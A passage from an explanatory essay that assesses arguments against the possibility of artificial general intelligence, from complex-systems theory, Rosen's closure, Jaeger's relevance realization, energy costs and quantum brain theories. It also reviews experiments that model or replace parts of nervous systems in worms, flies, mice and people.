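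## Arguments from complex systems and living matter

Landgrebe and Smith made their case against AGI in a 2022 book and restated it in October 2026. In outline, it runs:

- L1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living person in natural and social surroundings.
- L2. Mathematics can't model complex systems adequately, because they are non-ergodic.
- L3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
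- L4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can describe with explicit equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system as long as it stays under control. A complex system takes in energy from outside, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed set of states that anyone could list in advance. By this definition, nearly everything in nature is a complex system, including every organism.

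### One gambler and many gamblers

A process is ergodic if following one example of it for a long time gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. One person who rolls a die 6,000 times and 6,000 people who roll it once each will both average about 3.5. If *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> and so on are one person's results, then as *n* grows

(*X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub> + … + *X<sub>n</sub>*) / *n* → E[*X*]

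where E[*X*] is the average over everyone who might be rolling.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

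If everyone starts with £100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52p left. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. A few extremely lucky players raise the average.

Machine learning relies on a similar match between averages. Training reduces a program's average error on a set of examples, in the hope that its average error on future cases will be small too. Statistical theory supports that hope if the examples and the future cases come from the same probability distribution. A program trained on supermarket sales from 2019 would have predicted sales badly in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is always changing in this way, so no sample of past behaviour is ever adequate.

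The gamble is a poor illustration of L2, because anyone can model it completely with two multipliers and a coin toss. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regular pattern, so non-ergodicity isn't what makes a system impossible to model. Their definition also makes ergodicity depend on what we measure. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the logarithm of the multiplier in each round is ergodic, with an average of about −0.053 both for one player over time and for many players at once.

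Landgrebe and Smith are right that a trained program is no longer guaranteed to do well when the distribution changes, but it can still do well. A program that has learned the rule for addition can add two numbers that nobody has added before. People have no guarantee either, and the supermarket's managers were also surprised in March 2020. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't cope with sequences of text missing from their training material. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is hard to reconcile with this prediction, because nobody had written such a proof for a model to learn.

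### Rapaport's exchange with Landgrebe and Smith

Rapaport argues that L2 could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems (the "Epistemic Cannot") or that no method of modelling them could exist (the "Logical Cannot"). He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. They cite the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but offer no comparable proof. Instead, they review existing methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution in mathematics that a better method would require.

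Rapaport also doubts that an AGI would need such a good model. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport would be satisfied with a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that a machine will sometimes miss a pun or answer a desperate cry for help with a routine question, but people do too. An AGI only has to come within the range of human ability. Engineers also don't need a full analysis of everything they build. The book's own examples of systems that mathematics can't fully analyse include steam engines and computers.

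Landgrebe and Smith replied to Rapaport that people can't produce the required model at any level of exactness, so their argument doesn't depend on perfection. Their example was a foraging parrot that meets a new situation and masters it without trial and error. They argued that human mathematics can describe only regularities, and that the parrot is dealing with something irregular.

Rapaport had asked what turbulence, one of their examples of a complex process, has to do with cognition. They answered that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of turbulence. But blood flows fairly smoothly through most healthy vessels in the brain. Even if it didn't, thinking could depend on a supply of blood without depending on every eddy in it, just as a laptop needs electricity but gives the same answers when the supply fluctuates slightly.

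Their reply removes the demand for perfection but makes L2 harder to believe. In 2026 they described language models as partial models of a complex system and accepted that these get syntax mostly right. So mathematics can model some of what people do, and the question is how much. We can't infer from non-ergodicity where the limit is, or whether it falls below the ability of an ordinary adult.

### How the brain copes

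Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical and that it copes with non-ergodic processes. If it does so using a model of its surroundings, a partial model must be good enough, because they hold that nobody can have an adequate one. If it copes without a model, a machine may not need one either.

Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the brain copes with its surroundings because it is itself a complex system, whereas engineers can build only logic systems. The argument then depends on the machine rather than its surroundings, and it needs the premise that no logic system could cope as well as a person does. That premise is very close to the conclusion they wanted to prove. It is also doubtful that engineers can build only logic systems. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that a nuclear reactor becomes a complex system when it goes out of control, so people have built at least one kind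 of machine that can run a complex process, though they did not intend it to.

Their argument also assumes that engineers cannot build intelligence without first having a mathematical model of it. Rapaport reconstructs this as the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. He objects that this treats the brain and intelligence as the same thing, when AI research is partly an attempt to find out whether intelligence can exist without a brain.

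### Turing's Wager

In 1950, Turing responded to a related argument that a person can't be a machine because no set of laws tells us what people will do. He replied that we can never be sure we have searched long enough for such laws. To show how hard it can be to work out even a simple system's rules from its behavior, he described a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester. Given a sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to a number they hadn't tried, and he doubted that a thousand years would be enough. In that time, at two seconds each, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies, covering fewer than two in every million sixteen-digit numbers.

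Writers on neuroscience have since called this argument Turing's Wager. If nobody can work out a small program by watching it for a thousand years, nobody is likely to work out a complete mathematical model of a brain in a reasonable time. Unlike Turing's observer, neuroscientists can look inside the brain as well as at its behaviour, though how much this helps is disputed.

The wager supports Landgrebe and Smith's claim that people can't obtain a full model of the brain. But Turing was defending the possibility of thinking machines, and his example shows why the claim doesn't rule them out. A person wrote the Manchester program, and it followed exact rules. People who can't reconstruct a program from its replies may still be able to write one that does the same kind of job.

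In the same paper Turing proposed a way to build an intelligent machine without modelling an adult mind. Engineers would write a fairly simple program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then teach it. He expected its teachers would often have little idea what was going on inside it. This is a fair description of how companies now train neural networks. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on the same point: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

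### Searle's causal powers

Other critics base their objections on what computers are made of, or on how their parts depend on one another. In 1980 John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with a book of rules in English for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because he would be doing everything the program does.

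*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) recounts that Searle thought brains were machines of a kind, and that another machine could think if it had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and he thought a simulation of a brain would likewise lack what produces a mind. He never established what these powers are, so an engineer can't use his view to determine which materials would have them.

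The room's excellent answers are a premise of the story, so the story can't show that a computer would give worse ones. The storm also differs from most intellectual work. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but Rapaport points out that an emulation of a process that deals in information can be the real thing. For example, a proof written by a simulated mathematician can be valid.

### Rosen's closed loops

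The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued, in work that began in 1958, that organisms are organised in a way that no machine can be. His argument uses Aristotle's idea of an efficient cause, which is whatever brings about a change, such as the carpenter who makes a table. A hammer gets both its existence and its purpose from people. *A Matter of Time* (2026) explains that in an organism, by contrast, the organism's own processes produce and maintain every component that acts as an efficient cause. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation".

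His model has three processes:

- Metabolism, *f*, turns nutrients, *A*, into products, *B*.
- Repair, Φ, uses the products to make a new *f* when the old one wears out.
- Replication, β, uses *f* to make a new Φ.

Something must then make β, and something else must make that, apparently without end. Rosen avoided this regress by letting one of the products of metabolism, *b*, do the job of β. When Φ acts on *b*, it makes a particular *f*. If only one possible Φ could have made that *f* from *b*, then *b* and *f* together determine Φ. This closes the loop, so nothing outside the system has to make any of the three processes.

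Rosen concluded that no Turing machine could simulate a system closed in this way. Both the loop and the conclusion have drawn objections. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that closure doesn't follow from Rosen's construction and that he should have presented it as a postulate about living things. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson also note in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling* (2024) that the condition that only one Φ could have made *f* is very restrictive. According to *Integral Biomathics*, Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho found that Rosen's central proof that living systems are not mechanisms was wrong, although they thought the idea behind it was important.

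López-Díaz and colleagues trace Rosen's conclusion to the difficulty of capturing self-reference in a step-by-step computation. But self-reference isn't a general obstacle to computers. The program D in the proof of Gödel's theorem searches for proofs about itself, and any competent programmer could write it. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* goes some way towards a direct test by representing Rosen's scheme as a single metabolic pathway in a formal language for interacting processes. A defender of Rosen could object that he intended the scheme to cover an organism's entire metabolism, so a single pathway leaves out most of what he meant.

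López-Díaz and colleagues propose that a group of simple machines exchanging messages could model an organism even if one such machine couldn't. They also call the processes of life hypercomputational. But one ordinary computer can simulate any finite group of ordinary programs that exchange messages, by running a step of each in turn. To compute more than a Turing machine can, the group would need something more, such as infinitely many members or a member that was already a hypercomputer.

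Bishop and Nasuto are more confident. They treat Rosen's result as a mathematical proof that his former student Aloisius Louie completed. They describe closure as all or nothing, and say that adding parts to a machine can no more achieve it than stacking bricks can reach the Moon. They don't discuss the objections to Rosen's proof.

Even if this argument is right, closure is not enough for general intelligence, since a bacterium has closure and can't do algebra. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without closure, so we would need a separate reason to think general intelligence requires it. Bishop and Nasuto don't give one for intelligence judged by performance, because they are writing about consciousness. They imagine a "zombie mouse" that finds food and avoids predators like a real mouse but has no experiences and no stake in what happens to it. They also allow that people might build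 a conscious artefact if it had the right physical organisation.

Bishop and Nasuto don't think that living tissue alone would be enough. In an experiment that Nasuto helped to run, a culture of rat nerve cells received signals from a robot's sensors and steered the robot. They report no sign that the system had any understanding or purpose of its own, which they attribute to the lack of a whole living body. They are more impressed by *Stentor*, a single-celled creature that gradually stops flinching when someone taps it repeatedly. Its learning consists of chemical changes to its receptors. This shows that a creature can learn without a brain, which doesn't rule out learning by a computer.

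### Jaeger's large world

Another biological critic does make claims about performance. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, lists seven parts of general intelligence. Algorithms can handle the first three, which are reasoning, solving problems and at least some kinds of learning. Jaeger thinks that they can't handle the other four:

- using common sense
- setting and adjusting their own goals
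- dealing with ambiguous or ill-defined situations
- finding new ways to represent what they know

The argument starts from differences between organisms and programs. An organism makes itself and has a first goal of its own, to stay alive, while a program gets its goals from people. In a cell, genes carry the instructions for enzymes, and enzymes read and copy the genes, so the cell's "software" and "hardware" produce each other. Computer engineers keep the two apart so that one machine can run many programs. Finally, an organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading and it has to work out what its problems are, while a program lives in a "small world" of already well-defined data and rules.

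In a large world, an animal first has to decide which of countless features of its surroundings matter. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because a program needs a list of things to search through, and drawing up that list already requires knowing what is relevant. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing that the process can't be formalised in any organism, from bacteria to people. They conclude that cognition isn't fundamentally computational and that algorithms can't truly improvise.

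Yet a bacterium finds food in a simple way. It swims in a roughly straight line, tumbles at random to change direction, and tumbles less often when food is becoming more concentrated. A short program can steer a simulated bacterium to simulated food in the same way. Neither the bacterium nor the program has to search through everything that might be relevant, because evolution or a programmer has already determined what it responds to. Brains and machines can both refine that starting point by learning.

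Jaeger and colleagues could reply that food matters to the bacterium, which will die without it, whereas nothing matters to the program. That may be true, but it doesn't concern what the program can do. Relevance has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means usefulness for a task, simple programs can pick out what is relevant to some extent. If it means that something is at stake for the system, a system with nothing at stake might still do the task.

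Similarly, a machine that could do any intellectual task on request would be an AGI even if it never wanted anything. An architect who designs whatever her clients ask for is using her general intelligence on other people's goals. The machine would need to set smaller goals along the way, such as checking the soil before designing the foundations, but Jaeger accepts that programs can select among tasks without direct human intervention.

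Separating software from hardware also does not prevent a program from learning about the world. Jaeger objects that a robot's sensors turn the world into symbols according to rules that someone else provided. But an astronomer studying a distant galaxy may have only numbers from a radio telescope that other people designed, and she can still make discoveries about the galaxy.

Jaeger also grants that a computer can emulate self-producing systems, as John von Neumann did with self-reproducing patterns on a grid. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. That would satisfy argument B, which concerns artefacts in general. The case against digital AGI rests on the four abilities that algorithms supposedly lack, and we can test for those abilities by giving computers tasks that require them.

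### The cost of changing the medium

Another argument is that, even if a computer might reproduce the brain's functions in principle, doing so isn't feasible in practice. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), calls a system "practically medium independent" if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do and that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material. Laptop software meets both conditions, but Chirimuuta argues that the brain doesn't.

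The reason is that a system can do more with the same material by using more of the material's physical properties. Suppose you signal to a friend across a field with one arm. If you use only "up" and "down", each signal carries one bit of information. If your friend can distinguish eight angles, each signal carries three bits, because 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, but the code becomes harder to transfer to something that moves differently, such as a lamp. Digital computers use the equivalent of "up" and "down". This makes them reliable and easy to program, but it leaves most of what their materials could do unused, and they also use energy to keep everything else, such as temperature, from interfering.

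Chirimuuta argues that because nerve cells take a lot of resources to build and run, brains evolved to exploit whatever their materials offer. Besides sending electrical pulses, nerve cells exchange many kinds of molecules, and each cell has its own set of chemical sensors. The artificial neural networks in today's AI leave out nearly all of this. A computer could simulate the chemistry, but Chirimuuta thinks that doing so for a whole brain would take an impossible amount of energy. If so, engineering living tissue would be the only feasible way to build human-like AGI, barring a breakthrough in some other kind of hardware.

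Chirimuuta limits this conclusion to "human-like" AGI, which includes consciousness and understanding and works by approximating what the brain does. Digital systems might still have an "alien" kind of intelligence. Chirimuuta also hasn't calculated how much energy human-like AGI would need, and leaves open whether it would exceed the energy people can produce now or the energy they could ever produce.

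Copying how a brain does a task can also take far more computation than the task requires. A solar-powered calculator multiplies faster than any person, using much less than a thousandth of a watt. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of someone doing long multiplication would take an enormous amount of computation, but nobody needs such a simulation to get the answer. The brain may be extremely efficient for something made of cells, but evolution had no way to build it from silicon.

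How much of the chemistry affects intelligence is also uncertain. Some of it keeps cells alive, and some may save energy without changing what a person says or does. Chirimuuta argues that evolution had no reason to keep such functions separate from thinking. But Chirimuuta also mentions a 2018 study in which a very simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

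### Twenty watts

Chirimuuta quotes a comparison between a brain, which uses about 17 watts, and a large computing cluster, which uses about 2 megawatts, or roughly 120,000 times as much. But the two do different work, since a cluster may run weather forecasts that no brain could calculate. A fairer comparison would start from the computing power needed to match a brain.

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain differ enormously. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> at less than 10%. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a whole brain in real time, and their figures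 rose steeply with the level of detail in the emulation.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second at the low precision that AI programs typically use, and draws up to 700 watts. At that rate, the estimates imply:

| What the computer has to do | Calculations per second | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's performance (Carlsmith) | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 700 watts |
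| Emulate a network of cells sending pulses (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | 700 kilowatts |
| Emulate the cells' electrical behaviour in detail (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 million | 7 gigawatts |
| Emulate the cells' metabolism as well (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 billion | 7 terawatts |

These figures are too low for a real machine because they are based on every chip running at full speed and leave out cooling and memory. Storing one byte for each of a hundred trillion connections would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s. Newer chips, though, do more calculations per watt.

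Even the machine in the first row would use about 40 times as much power as a brain, so Chirimuuta is right that brains are remarkably efficient. But a machine doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain to be feasible. The machine in the second row would use about as much electricity as 600 American homes. A large nuclear reactor, which produces about a gigawatt, could run enough H100s to exceed Carlsmith's 10<sup>21</sup>. If an AGI had to reproduce the brain's metabolism, one machine would need about twice as much electricity as all the world's power stations now generate, so it would be infeasible with anything like present hardware.

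The energy argument therefore depends on how much of the brain's detail, if any, a machine has to reproduce. Researchers can investigate this by building models of nervous systems that omit some of the detail, or by replacing part of a living nervous system with a device, and seeing what still works.

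## Experiments that model or replace parts of nervous systems

Researchers have modelled and replaced parts of nervous systems, mostly in single cells and small animals. If a model without most of the chemistry still does what the original does, the missing chemistry probably wasn't essential for that task. Replacing a part with a device tests this more directly, because the rest of the animal has to work with the device.

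### One nerve cell

An artificial "neuron" in a typical AI system multiplies each input by a number, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the total. A nerve cell in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, receives thousands of inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, and inputs that arrive together on one branch can amplify each other. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how large an artificial network has to be to reproduce the way one such cell responds to its inputs.

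The researchers began with a detailed computer model of a rat neuron, which calculates the voltage along every branch. They sent it varied patterns of input, recorded when it fired, and trained networks of different sizes to predict its output to the nearest millisecond. A network needed seven layers of artificial neurons to match the model accurately. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, the molecules that cause much of the amplification. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

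Human cells seem harder to match. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared models of human and rat cells and found that networks of every depth tested predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. The size of the network needed also depends on its design. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated rat cell using fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the original network had millions.

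These networks imitated a simulated cell rather than a living one. Because the simulation already ran on a computer, the experiment couldn't show that a cell's behaviour is computable. It does show that one artificial neuron is a poor substitute for a real one, and that a modest number of artificial neurons can replace a very detailed model.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its usual adult form has 302 nerve cells. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, after some 15 years of tracing cells through electron microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a substance that affects another, and about 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells.

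Forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) share Chalmers's requirement that an emulation reproduce the original's internal processes and not just its behaviour. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. The leading worm model, BAAIWorm, includes 136 neurons. It has a simulated body and zigzags towards food much as a worm does, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that the model covers one kind of behaviour and isn't a copy of the whole nervous system.

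A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but it doesn't show how strongly, and it doesn't always show whether one cell excites or inhibits the other. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured some of this directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals differed from what models based on anatomy predicted. Using mutant worms, they traced part of the difference to molecules that cells release outside their synapses, which a wiring diagram doesn't record.

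Another approach ignores the wiring and learns from recordings of neural activity. Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained networks to predict how the activity would continue. The predictions held up for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take about 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms.

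The forty-year failure to emulate the worm's 302 neurons is hardly evidence for or against the view that nervous systems do something no computer can. Researchers have recorded only about half of the neurons at once, and they know the electrical properties of only a few in detail. These gaps would have prevented an emulation whether or not the worm is computable. If researchers had measured everything relevant and the simulation had still gone wrong, it would be fair to infer that the worm's nervous system does something a computer can't. The failure does suggest that a wiring diagram of a human brain, if anyone had one, would be far from enough to emulate it.

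### A fly brain from its wiring

The fruit fly is a better test of how much wiring alone can do. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of about 127,400 neurons from a new connectome of the fly's brain. Each cell has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level. When a connected cell fires, the voltage rises or falls in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires and resets. All the cells follow the same rules and differ only in their connections. The researchers adjusted only one number, how much each synapse changes the voltage, and took the other values from earlier work.

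They then compared the model with live flies. In the largest test, they used light to switch on 106 types of cell, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis to feed. The model had predicted that 11 types would trigger this, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Only 14 types triggered extension, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model's correct predictions for 10 of those 14 types are more impressive than its overall score.

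The model also correctly predicted that a group of taste cells called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to salt, would suppress feeding. When Shiu and colleagues activated these cells in live flies offered weak sugar water, fewer flies extended their proboscis. Overall, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiment, or 84% without the 106 cell types. The wiring also mattered, since simulated sugar activated the main feeding motor neuron every time with the real connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 simulations with shuffled ones.

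Several of the model's failures had likely causes. Every cell in the model is silent until something excites it, so a cell that works by quieting others has no activity to reduce. The model also failed to reproduce the role of a cell that appears to communicate through neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that the model omits. It also leaves out learning, hunger and hormones. Still, a crude electrical model of the wiring reproduces much of what the brain does in simple responses to taste and touch.

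### Giving the model a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. It announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. A few of the brain model's outputs determined when separate controllers moved the legs to walk, turn or groom. The company chose the links between the brain model and the controllers partly by hand. Shiu, who now works there, told The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

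Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a realistic walk is weak evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. All the learning took place in the added network, and the researchers think a randomly connected "brain" would have done equally well.

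*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) avoided this problem by connecting simulated motor neurons to simulated muscles in a fixed way, with no learning. It used two connectomes, one from a female fly and one from a male, each covering the brain and nerve cord and containing about 160,000 neurons. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in every run, and a leg resisted when its joint was pushed. But neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without an added controller.

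Muñoz Arias also replaced the simulated muscles with artificial devices, including electric motors, in 20 arrangements. The leg's resistance persisted in all 20 with the male wiring and in 19 with the female wiring. This reflex evidently depends on the wiring and not on the exact machinery that produces the force.

In another part of the study, Muñoz Arias rebuilt a virtual fly whose makers had reported that it found food by smell only when its wiring was intact. The rebuilt fly reached an average of 22.8 of 32 food sources with its wiring intact and 6.2 with its wiring shuffled. But a hand-written rule steered the fly, and the brain supplied only a single number that set the rule's strength. When Muñoz Arias fixed that number at 1, the intact fly reached 23.5 sources and the shuffled one 22.9. The comparison with shuffled wiring therefore did not show that the fly's circuits could navigate.

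Researchers are still uncertain why the wiring produces reflexes but not walking. The number of synapses may be a poor measure of a connection's strength, and the model leaves out most gap junctions and chemical signals that adjust whole circuits. The simulated body may also be wrong. A better simulation could fix all of these problems, so the result doesn't suggest that walking is uncomputable.

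### Mice and people

The gap between what computers can simulate and what anyone has measured is much wider for mammals. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, so most of the simulated wiring followed statistical rules. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues reported a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. They estimated its connections from brain scans, which can't show individual synapses. The largest human sample mapped in detail is less than a millionth of the brain.

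These simulations show that computers can model very large numbers of simplified neurons, but not that the result thinks like a mouse or a person, and their makers did not say that it does.

A stricter test is to intervene in a living brain and see whether a model predicts the effect. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on recordings from mice, then tested how well the networks predicted the effect of switching groups of cells off with light. Generic networks did poorly, even when they had fitted the recordings well. Networks with some biological features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, did better. So two models can fit the same observations even though only one of them predicts well what happens when conditions change.

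### Helping a memory circuit and replacing a cell

People need the hippocampus, a part of the brain, to form new memories of events. Within it, a region called CA3 sends signals to a region called CA1. Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. From the electrode recordings, the researchers built a mathematical model that calculates from the firing of CA3 cells how CA1 cells fire when a patient remembers successfully. They then stimulated CA1 electrically in the calculated pattern while the patient looked at a new picture.

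In results published in 2018, the stimulation improved patients' short-term memory by 37% over their own baseline, and their later recognition of the pictures by about 35%. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried fixed stimulation patterns meant to help with particular kinds of content, such as animals or buildings. Memory performance changed significantly in 22.4% of patient-category combinations, improving nearly twice as often as it worsened.

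The device, which researchers call a prosthesis, can assist the hippocampus but can't replace it. The patients' CA3 cells were still firing, the CA1 cells still had to respond to the stimulation, and the rest of the brain still had to store and use the memory. Hampson's group makes the same distinction in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, writing that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus when the tissue no longer works.

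Experiments on rats have come somewhat closer. In 2011 Berger and colleagues used a drug to disrupt the hippocampus in rats that had learned a memory task, and stimulation from their model restored much of the lost performance. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, stimulation with patterns from trained rats improved the performance of rats that had never faced the task's long delays. The model had captured something about the signals that is useful in more than one brain, although living cells still did most of the processing.

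Some devices have replaced small parts of nervous systems. A cochlear implant does the job of damaged hair cells in the ear by turning sound into electrical pulses for the auditory nerve. In 2000 Attila Szűcs and colleagues built an electronic neuron to replace part of a circuit that produces rhythms in a lobster's stomach. When they connected it in both directions to living cells whose rhythm had broken down, the normal rhythm returned. This is good evidence that the missing cell's contribution to the rhythm didn't have to come from living matter, but it is only weak evidence about reasoning.

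### Does the brain depend on quantum effects?

Everything in the brain is quantum in the sense that quantum mechanics explains how atoms form molecules, but it also explains how transistors work. Penrose and Hameroff make a much stronger claim about microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that give a nerve cell its shape and carry materials around inside it. In their theory, the proteins in many microtubules enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines several arrangements, until gravity makes it collapse into one. Penrose suggests that this collapse is the uncomputable process behind mathematical understanding.

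The expected time before a collapse is roughly

*τ* ≈ *ħ* / *E*<sub>G</sub>

where *ħ* is a constant of quantum theory and *E*<sub>G</sub> measures the gravitational difference between the arrangements. To affect thought, a superposition would have to last for something like 25 milliseconds, the period of a common brain rhythm.

A superposition is hard to maintain in a warm, wet brain because nearby molecules interact with it and spread its special quantum properties into the surroundings, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that decoherence would take about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds for a microtubule and as little as 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds for a firing neuron. Nerve cells take a thousandth of a second or more to do anything, which is at least ten billion times as long.

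Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in their theory. They calculated that theirs would last 10 to 100 millionths of a second, which is still at least 250 times too short. They suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might protect the superposition for long enough, but they did not measure this.

In 2023, Aarat Kalra and colleagues showed that energy from ultraviolet light travels about 6.6 billionths of a metre along microtubules, further than standard theory predicted, and that two anaesthetics shorten the distance. In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs that microtubules show superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together as a quantum system. Both effects last far less than a millionth of a second.

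Also in 2024, Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Michael Wiest, who worked on that experiment, argued in a 2025 review that findings like these support the quantum theory. But the drug would also affect microtubules' ordinary functions, so the delay is at most evidence that microtubules have some role in anaesthesia.

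In the simplest version of the proposed gravitational collapse, charged particles should give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and in 2021 they reported too little of it for that version to be right. Penrose's own version doesn't predict the radiation, so their result doesn't rule it out.

None of these experiments detected a superposition lasting anywhere near 25 milliseconds, or found that a superposition affected an animal's behavior. Even if one had, that wouldn't show that the brain can do something computers can't, because a Turing machine can compute anything a quantum computer can. If the brain were a quantum computer, an ordinary computer might be too slow to simulate it, but people are already building quantum computers.

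A digital AGI would be impossible in principle only if the brain used the uncomputable physics that Penrose hopes for. Long-lasting quantum states in microtubules would not be evidence of such physics, because standard quantum theory allows them and is computable in all the usual cases. Nobody has yet written down the theory that would include the uncomputable step.

### Same outputs, different workings

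Even a model that matched a brain's outputs perfectly might not work as the brain does. *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, 2025) explains why by comparing two cases of copying. European potters trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain could judge their success by comparing materials, since anything hard, white and translucent in the right ways was porcelain. But when the Soviet Union and its allies copied IBM's System/360 computers, they wanted machines that would run the same programs, and the copies did so with different circuits. Someone who knew only that both machines gave the same answers couldn't have worked out how either one was built.

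Guest and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists are wrong to treat a match between an artificial network and brain data as proof that the two work alike. This is a serious warning for anyone trying to understand the brain, and the digital sphinx is an extreme example of what can go wrong. The warning matters much less if AGI is judged by performance. The Soviet machines were real computers, and a customer who needed to run a payroll had no reason to care about their circuits. Their success is mildly encouraging for AGI because it shows that a copy can preserve a function while changing nearly everything else.

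The comparison is less encouraging about feasibility. The Soviet engineers knew how computers worked in general, could test each part separately and had IBM's manuals, whereas nobody has a manual for the brain.

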